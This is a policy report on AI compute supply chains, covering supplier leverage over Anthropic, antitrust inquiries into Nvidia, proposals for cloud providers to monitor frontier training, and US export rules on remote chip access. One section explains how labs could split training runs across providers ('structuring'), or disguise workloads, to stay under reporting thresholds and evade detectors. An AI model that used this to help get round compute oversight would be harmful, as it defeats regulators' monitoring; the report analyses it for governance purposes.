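SpaceX has the clearest power to withdraw capacity from a frontier lab, because it can cancel its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end. If SpaceX gave notice as early as possible, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

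Losing SpaceX's capacity would be serious for Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the $9.8 billion it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its total spending will grow as other capacity opens, but SpaceX will probably still be one of its largest sources of compute in early 2027.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, also claimed in May that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

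After the initial periods, SpaceX can cancel without giving a reason, so the clause would add little to its power. The clause would matter if it let SpaceX act sooner or without 90 days' notice.

Musk later said that SpaceX had wanted a short lease so that it could take the capacity back if its own needs grew. In July, however, he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly," according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. He made the promise in a post on X, which is a weak safeguard, particularly from someone who had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years and that the main uncertainty was Musk.

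### Equity stakes and commercial information

Amazon and Google cannot control Anthropic through shareholder votes. Zvi explains that their Class N shares carry no voting rights and that a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters.

An investor can still influence a lab by attaching conditions to its money. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Depending on the milestones, such a promise could encourage a lab to buy more from its investor. Two people familiar with Amazon's earlier investment told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use Amazon's chips was separate from it (*The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment*).

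A supplier that owns a stake in a lab also has a reason to keep the lab healthy. At a valuation of $2 trillion, Google's stake of about 14% would be worth roughly $280 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend on Google's cloud by 2033. Google would lose a lot of money if it damaged Anthropic to help its own Gemini models.

Cloud companies that sell Claude can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Reuters reports that Anthropic warned this could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell its models. For instance, a cloud company that knows what a large customer pays for Claude could offer that customer its own model for slightly less.

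### The labs' counter-power

Anthropic protects itself against supplier power mainly by renting TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs from several companies. Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, sees this as a deliberate effort to avoid depending on one cloud or one type of chip. OpenAI has depended more on a single company. In 2025, it paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors, though it has since signed large contracts with other suppliers.

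Anthropic's contracts are less diverse than its list of suppliers, because some suppliers provide the same kind of chip. Broadcom and Google both provide TPUs, so a problem with TPU production would affect both. Together they account for about $276 billion, or 42%, of the $657 billion in the eight contracts Anthropic disclosed in October. Most of the other large contracts are for Nvidia chips.

Having several suppliers also helps a lab little if none has spare capacity. Rolfes, in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs, but distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits.

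Suppliers also need the labs for more than their payments. Amazon wants to show that its chips can train leading models, and Anthropic's use of them helps persuade other customers. Anthropic also helps Amazon improve its product. When Amazon lent it a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in the software that turns AI programs into instructions for the chip.

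### When a large debt strengthens the debtor

A large debt to a supplier strengthens a lab's position when the supplier would struggle to replace the lab's payments. Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic and Google together now provide more than half, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

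If SpaceX replaced Anthropic with a higher-paying customer, it would lose $3.1 billion for every month the chips stood idle and would need time to earn that back from the higher rent.

| New customer's rent | Time to recover from one idle month | Time to recover from three idle months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% higher | 2 months | 6 months |
| 25% higher | 4 months | 12 months |
| 10% higher | 10 months | 30 months |
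| The same or lower | Never | Never |

In late 2026, SpaceX had more bargaining power than Anthropic. CoreWeave had raised its prices by 37.5% since July, and SpaceX could look for a new customer during the notice period, so its chips might never stand idle. If rents fell, Anthropic could demand a discount by threatening to leave.

Anthropic's debt probably gives it more power over Broadcom, because few other companies run their software on TPUs. If Anthropic could no longer pay, Broadcom might accept a lower rent rather than take back the racks and cover the lenders' losses. But Anthropic could not convincingly threaten to default while it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, because Broadcom could sue for the full rent.

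Google and Amazon have similar reasons to accept easier terms in a crisis, since Anthropic's failure would cost them money as shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund fears that such connections could cause a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

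### Has a supplier cut off a lab?

Anthropic's disclosures and the press coverage of its contracts document no case of a supplier withdrawing or refusing capacity in order to influence a frontier lab. On November 11, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. As of November 17, Infobae had found no report of a cancellation notice.

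The lack of cases is weak evidence that suppliers do not use their leverage. A lab has little reason to publicize a threat from a company it still needs, and it may never learn why its order arrived late.

Nvidia came closest to open control with the approved-customer rule in its revenue-sharing program. The rule would have affected which AI companies could get chips, and some neoclouds resisted it.

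### Official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power, make it costly for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have also sent letters about Google's partnership with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Lab That Costs $75 Billion to Keep Alive* (2026).

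The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. It sent the company questionnaires in 2024 and, according to Kirkwood, a subpoena that September. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when the department was asking about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices and whether the company had pressured customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. Such investigations often take years and do not always lead to a lawsuit.

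The department is also examining two recent deals:

- **Groq:** Nvidia licensed technology from this chip startup and hired its engineers in a deal worth $20 billion. Officials are reviewing whether the companies structured it to limit antitrust scrutiny, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*.
- **Hugging Face:** Nvidia has agreed to buy this platform, which developers use to share AI models, for $12.93 billion. Officials have asked whether Nvidia could use it to harm competitors. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says the platform will keep working with other chip companies.

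European authorities had not gone as far by December 2025, when Kirkwood described antitrust efforts against Nvidia as largely stalled. The EU had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's business practices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and five other large technology companies, but had not formally acted. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and raised concerns about its software and its investments in AI cloud companies in a market study the following June. Kirkwood argues that governments that want to build AI infrastructure quickly have less reason to confront the company that supplies the chips.

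### Tying, exclusive dealing and vertical foreclosure

**Tying** means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. It can be illegal if the seller has market power in the first product and uses it to restrict competition in the second. The Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Bundle discounts are common and often legal, but a customer that cannot get enough GPUs without buying the extra equipment has a stronger complaint than one that is only offered a discount.

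**Exclusive dealing** means that a customer agrees not to buy from the seller's competitors. US courts look mainly at how much of the market such contracts close off, and for how long. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court wrote that a violation usually requires closing off roughly 40% to 50% of the market, but that a monopolist can break the law with less. The Ohio campus deal lasts long enough to raise concern, but it covers one site and closes off only a small part of the market. The case against Nvidia would be stronger if it obtained similar terms at many large sites, or if it punished customers for buying from competitors, as US officials have suspected.

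**Vertical foreclosure** is when a company denies competitors something they need, or charges them more for it, to help its own business at another level of the supply chain. Google would be doing this if it withheld TPUs from Anthropic to help Gemini. US law usually lets a company refuse to serve a competitor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which AI companies compete with the app developers that use their models. It concludes that US antitrust law is unlikely to stop AI companies from degrading or denying service to these developers, and suggests a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers.

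A foreclosure case against a cloud company would also be difficult because no single company owns most of the world's AI computing power. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter. Anthropic's contract with Google protects it better than competition law does, because Anthropic could sue for breach if Google stopped supplying the promised TPUs before July 2033, without having to prove that Google had harmed competition. Anthropic would have no such claim against SpaceX if SpaceX cancelled their contract with proper notice.

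Competition law is stricter when suppliers act together. If several agreed to deny chips to a lab, even for safety reasons, they could face a claim of an illegal boycott.

### The defense that credit support helps smaller clouds

Nvidia can argue that its support increases competition. Small neoclouds that can borrow against its promises can compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which gives AI companies more places to rent from.

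This is a good argument about the cloud market but a weaker one about chips, because the new clouds buy Nvidia's hardware. US courts usually weigh a restriction's benefits against its harm and ask whether the company could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

Nvidia's rule about approved customers would be hard to defend on that test, because Nvidia could have set minimum credit standards without choosing the customers itself. Having promised to rent unsold capacity, it has some reason to care whether other customers can pay, and several small customers may be safer than one large one. According to Mint, some Nvidia employees told current and potential partners that the program could attract antitrust scrutiny.

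The Ohio campus raises a similar question. Nvidia can reasonably object to guaranteeing a building that its competitors' chips would fill. But its guaranty ends early if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating, while the commitment to use Nvidia's systems lasts at least 20 years. Unless one of the limited exceptions applies, OpenAI could still have to use Nvidia's chips at the site long after it stopped needing the guaranty.

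## What can each company in the chain see, and what could it report to a regulator?

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it needs those numbers for billing. A regulator could use the same records to check whether a lab has trained a very large model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) built on this idea and proposed four roles for compute providers, by which they mean any company that supplies computing power on a large scale, even if only to its own AI teams.

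### The four roles of a compute provider

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the building, servers and network against theft and sabotage | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on its customers and how much computing they use | Highly feasible, since providers already do this |
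| Verification | Checks who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much computing that takes | Likely feasible for large jobs, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcement | Limits or ends a customer's access | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model unless the provider can see the customer's code or data |

Heim and colleagues compare these roles with the duties of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Reporting is a separate duty. A provider might keep its records private until a regulator with legal authority asks for them, or the law might require it to report every very large training run.

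There is good evidence that providers have useful records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others, including CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda. More recently, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) reported in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a SemiAnalysis investigation, that one neocloud had accidentally given them access to monitoring data for all its customers. The data included how busy the chips were, how much data moved between them and how many requests some customers' AI models received.

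### The know-your-customer proposal

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that sell enough computing power to train a frontier model. The duty would apply only to customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, defined as a total number of arithmetic operations.

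The provider would identify the customer's directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. It would ask what the computing is for, check the names against sanctions lists and report high-risk customers to the government. It would also track each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

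Egan and Heim also want providers to investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets capacity. Some neocloud customers are resellers, so a provider that checked only its direct customers could miss the company using the chips. The monitoring data that Nanos and colleagues saw included these resellers' own customers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a newer version of the idea, in which cloud companies would report each customer's total computing twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors, with billing records as evidence. This would create a useful history, but a three-month training run could start and finish between two reports.

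### What each company in a layered lease can see

Heim and colleagues mostly describe a single provider that runs the data center and deals directly with the AI company. The table applies their analysis to the Beacon Point chain, in which Nvidia is reportedly the tenant. The cloud operator's column comes from Heim and colleagues, and the other three are inferences from the companies' roles and contracts.

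| | Landlord, Hut 8 (inferred) | Tenant, Nvidia (inferred) | Cloud operator, Lambda (established) | Lab, Anthropic (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the lab | Not from its own lease | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw | Whole building | Whole building, if it pays or passes on the electricity bill | Each cluster, and often each server | Its own servers |
| Number of chips | Rough estimate from the power draw | Chips it sold to Lambda | Exact number | Exact number |
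| Network traffic | None | None | Amount, timing and destination | All its own traffic |
| Duration | When power use rises and falls | When power use rises and falls | Hours of use by each customer | Length of each job |
| Workload | Perhaps signs of training in the power draw | Perhaps signs of training in the power draw | Probably the type of work, but not the code or data | Everything |
| What it could switch off | Power to the building | Lambda's use of the building, if their agreement allows it | The customer's account and chips | Any of its own jobs |

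The cloud operator is the most useful outside source for a regulator because it can match a named customer to the number of chips and hours it uses. A landlord normally knows much less. For example, Ionic Digital charges Nscale $65 a month per kilowatt at a site in Texas, according to measuredai, and Nscale uses the site to serve Microsoft. To calculate that rent, Ionic needs to know the site's power capacity, but not the number of chips or who uses them.

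A landlord also has only a crude way to enforce a rule, which is to cut the power. That would stop every job in the building and would probably breach the lease unless the landlord had a legal order.

No ordinary cloud operator runs the TPUs that Anthropic leases and places in Fluidstack's buildings. The lessor knows how many racks it has delivered, and Fluidstack can probably measure their power use. But if the rent doesn't depend on how much Anthropic uses the chips, no outside company needs to record the hours they run. A know-your-customer rule based on billing records would work poorly here. Heim and colleagues discuss the same problem for labs that own their data centers, and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

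### From chip-hours to training operations

A provider can estimate a customer's computing from its bill with this formula:

Total operations = peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Heim and colleagues give an example with 60,000 Nvidia H100s that run for 90 days at 34% utilization and perform about 10²⁶ operations. This was the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Their result implies a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip:

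6.3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7,776,000 × 60,000 ≈ 10²⁶

A regulator would have to specify which peak speed to use, because peak speed varies with the chip version and number format, and a higher speed would raise the total.

If one provider supplied all the chips, Egan and Heim's warnings would come on day 45 and day 72, and the provider would have 18 more days to complete its checks. If the customer instead rented 20,000 chips from each of three providers, each provider would count about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the threshold, and none would reach the first warning. The table shows how the number of providers changes the result, assuming an equal split and no loss of efficiency.

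| Size of the training run | Number of providers | Operations at each | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| 10²⁷ | 11 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 91% |
| 10²⁷ | 21 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 48% |

Splitting work to stay under a reporting threshold is called structuring, a term from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by making several smaller ones.

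Heim and colleagues thought structuring would be hard for frontier models. They expected each new generation to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a customer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models, and at least 21 to avoid the 50% warning as well. This argument depends on the threshold staying close to what frontier models need. If better methods let a lab train an equally capable model with less computing, the lab might stay below the threshold with only two or three providers, or even one.

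Splitting a run has also become easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer training methods that need much less communication between chips, which makes structuring significantly more feasible.

Providers could detect a split run by comparing records. Seferis and Fist are optimistic about this in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. But competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a legal exemption, along with a cryptographic technique that lets two companies identify shared customers without revealing their full customer lists to each other.

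Leading labs split their computing among providers for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic disclosed contracts with eight large suppliers, so a regulator would need information from all of them, or from Anthropic itself, to know the company's total computing.

A provider's count can also make training look larger than it is. Lambda's 350 MW at Beacon Point could power about 245,000 H100s. At the speed and utilization in the example, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 22 days, even if Anthropic used them only to answer users' questions. The newer chips planned for the site would take less time. Egan and Heim add that experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times what the final training run needed. A provider can therefore use chip-hours to identify a very large customer, but not to establish that the customer has trained a very large model.

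### Can a provider tell training from serving?

Large training runs have recognizable features. Heim and colleagues expected them to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves users, by contrast, receives requests at irregular times.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether basic measurements from the chips are enough to detect training. They recorded nine readings once per second, including power, temperature and memory use, and used them to teach a program to recognize training without access to the customer's code, data or model. The program classified 98.2% of the workloads correctly, but only 43% to 87% of the most difficult ones when they were disguised.

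These results are promising, but they do not show that a provider could monitor a frontier lab this way. The largest machines in the test had eight chips. The program also flagged about 3% of non-training workloads. Heim and colleagues had warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to the government. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of training don't include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is inference, so it could look like serving a model to users.

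A power meter might detect AI training without access to the chips. In ordinary training, the chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so a data center's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, as long as the operator did not try to hide them. The meter only has to take two readings a second, so a landlord or a regulator could probably install one.

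But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other jobs with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector. The 96% figure allows for false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods. There are 288 such periods in a day, so a site with no training would cause about three false alarms daily, and a regulator would have to combine readings over a longer time.

Measurements support part of the idea. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a classifier that used physical signals detected 94% to 100% of undisguised training. Numerical precision is a less useful sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers, although training was once thought to need more precise numbers than inference.

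### Dedicated and encrypted systems

Frontier labs usually give their cloud operators less access than ordinary customers do. According to Nanos and colleagues, the labs rent bare-metal clusters, on which the customer controls all the software, and generally give the operator read-only access. The operator may not get the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, but it still controls the network. It can measure each server's power use and the traffic between servers, and it can disconnect the customer.

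Some newer chips support confidential computing, which uses encryption to keep a customer's code and data secret from the company that runs the machine. The provider then cannot inspect the work even if a regulator asks it to. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the same technology might let a lab prove a particular fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial data centers when Heim and colleagues wrote.

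Contracts also limit what providers can do. Cloud companies normally promise not to look at customer data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the system running or the law compels them. Chip-hours and power readings are less sensitive, but Heim and colleagues say providers should still state in their terms of service how they collect and use this data.

### Can neoclouds protect model weights?

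A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research institute RAND.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
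| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, which is roughly level 2. Some neoclouds do not reach even that level. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 neoclouds and found simple, known weaknesses at several of them. Some had not separated their customers' networks properly, and one used software more than two years out of date. At that provider, the testers used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines.

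These neoclouds exposed the information of customers including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. The providers fixed the problems or confirmed they had, but only a handful of those tested automatically tracked new security warnings. Large companies made mistakes too, including Microsoft, whose Azure cloud used an outdated Nvidia driver in the environments that Nanos and colleagues tested.

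Most of these weaknesses affect customers who share equipment, so they are less dangerous to a frontier lab that rents a whole cluster. The lab still depends on the operator to protect the building, the network and the systems that manage the servers. In a layered lease, the landlord may also control who enters the building. The lab can encrypt its weights and restrict its own staff's access, but it cannot easily check every contractor working for the other companies.

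Level 5 requires far more than ordinary cloud security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at this level as having state-level resources and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strict internal divisions and one-way data links. A neocloud that leases a standard building would probably have to redesign much of it to meet Level 5.

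Labs also have no settled security standard to put in their contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that labs and operators either treat AI sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls. A neocloud can therefore promise good security without committing to a specific level.

Better security can also make oversight harder. A lab that encrypts its work and limits the operator's access protects its weights but leaves the operator with less to report.

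### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), critics consider know-your-customer rules for cloud companies incompatible with privacy law. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal covers only a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. This reply is good for chip-hours and company names, but weaker for the personal details of directors and owners. The records would also need better protection than some neoclouds now provide, as the exposed monitoring data shows.

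US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Reporting on AI computing should cost much less, because only a few customers buy computing on this scale and they already negotiate their contracts with the provider's sales staff. But the expense would burden a neocloud with little profit more than Amazon or Google, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulation could strengthen the hyperscalers. The government would also have to check compliance, because US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

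A lab could avoid such rules by renting from a provider in a country without them. Egan and Heim accept that the US could not prevent this alone in the long term and recommend an international agreement. Heim and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies could also sell advanced chips only to countries with similar oversight. A frontier lab could not move quickly, because it signs contracts years ahead and few sites have enough power. A customer that needs only a few thousand chips could move much more easily.

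**Conflicts of interest.** Google owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceX is its landlord, so both have a financial reason to overlook a violation. Both also compete with Anthropic, so they might instead use what they learn about its training for their own benefit. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny when a provider and a lab have close ties, and rules that keep the two sufficiently independent. A regulator could also require providers to withhold these records from their own AI teams.

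**Models that anyone can download.** *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews this debate, concludes that oversight through cloud companies is necessary but insufficient. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on many providers' machines or on their own. Even harmful uses may involve too few operations to attract attention.

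## What do laws require of companies that sell, lease or host AI chips?

As of December 2026, no US law requires a cloud company to report a lab's large training run. US export rules require customer checks like those Egan and Heim proposed, but only for data centers abroad, and mainly to find customers from China. Chip sellers and labs have the clearest duties, while the companies between them have few unless their chips are outside the United States.

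| Company | In force | Proposed | Withdrawn or vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Export licenses, including for some data centers that serve Chinese customers | Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH Act | AI Diffusion Rule |
| Cloud provider | The same licenses, if its chips are abroad | Remote Access Security Act, 2024 customer-identification rule | Customer checks in California's SB 1047 |
| Data-center owner | A license duty for some sites abroad | Senator Warner's package | A special approval for trusted data centers |
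| Frontier lab | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Export control on model weights |

### Chip sellers

A seller needs a US license to ship advanced AI chips to China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses these licenses but reviews applications to ship some less powerful chips to China case by case, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

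By May 11, 2026, Commerce had used that exception to approve almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS is accepting comments on this one until January 19, 2027.

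BIS kept an older rule that extends US export controls to foreign-made chips. A controlled chip made by TSMC in Taiwan therefore remains subject to those controls even after another company builds it into a server abroad.

Since November 19, sellers have also needed a license to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with a US headquarters or parent can receive chips there without a license, but the seller must report the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

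The change affects Nvidia's support for neoclouds. Chips for the Indonesian campus of Firmus, a partner in Nvidia's revenue-sharing program, now need licenses unless the recipient or end user qualifies as a US company.

### The limit on computing for restricted customers

The November rule also covers chips that stay in an approved country but serve customers elsewhere. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center abroad will give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

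A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expressed the limit in terms of hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
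| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. A site with 758 H100s draws about 1 MW. At the speed and utilization in Heim and colleagues' example, those chips would take more than 19 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

"Knowledge" includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly likely. To show that it did not know, a seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data center refuses or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

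### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. It is not yet law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a measure on chipmaking equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law.

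Congress acted after allegations that Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List on November 23, restricting their access to US technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had not known of any chips being diverted. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

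Location checks could reveal that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was using a chip that had stayed in Malaysia.

### Why renting a chip differs from exporting it

Export law traditionally applies when goods, software or technology move to another country or another company. A customer that rents a chip over the internet sends data and gets results, but the chip does not move. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing power was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under that advice, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one in a third country.

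ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the best-known example. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described it as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for much of the roughly 3 GW of data-center capacity that Malaysia had added in a few years. These are an analyst's claims, and he did not specify which chips ByteDance rented.

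BIS now argues that some of these rentals were never legal. A rule from October 2023 required a license for chips destined "for an entity" based in China, even if the chips went to another country. According to BIS, the rule already covered any data center where a Chinese company bought the capacity or used more than half of it remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and they conflict with the agency's earlier advice on cloud services.

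The November rule avoids part of the problem by regulating the chip's use. If a data center starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing power to restricted customers, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, which requires a license. BIS calls this a logical extension of existing controls.

It is less clear whether the law allows this. The 2018 export control law does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) from Senator McCormick's office. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed more authority. A court challenge would probably focus on the duties of foreign cloud companies. The duty to get a license before shipping a chip is closer to ordinary export control and easier to defend.

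### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate has its own version. Neither is law, and both will lapse if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing them.

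The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, according to a summary on Congress Docket. The bill would let BIS require a license if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

This definition appears to include chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. A chip in a Texas data center has not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent it without triggering the rule. The Senate version may cover less than the House bill. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

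The AI OVERWATCH Act could settle part of the question first. Under a version that lawmakers circulated in November, Chinese companies could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely, and the ban would have no end date.

### Cloud providers

A cloud company with chips abroad must now know who its customers are and who owns those customers. It needs a license before it gives restricted customers more than the permitted amount of computing, even if it bought the chips before the rule existed. Companies that were already exceeding that amount when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

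BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that share resources and workloads over a network. The rule also covers indirect access, so a cloud company may need a license for a customer in Singapore if that customer trains models for a Chinese company.

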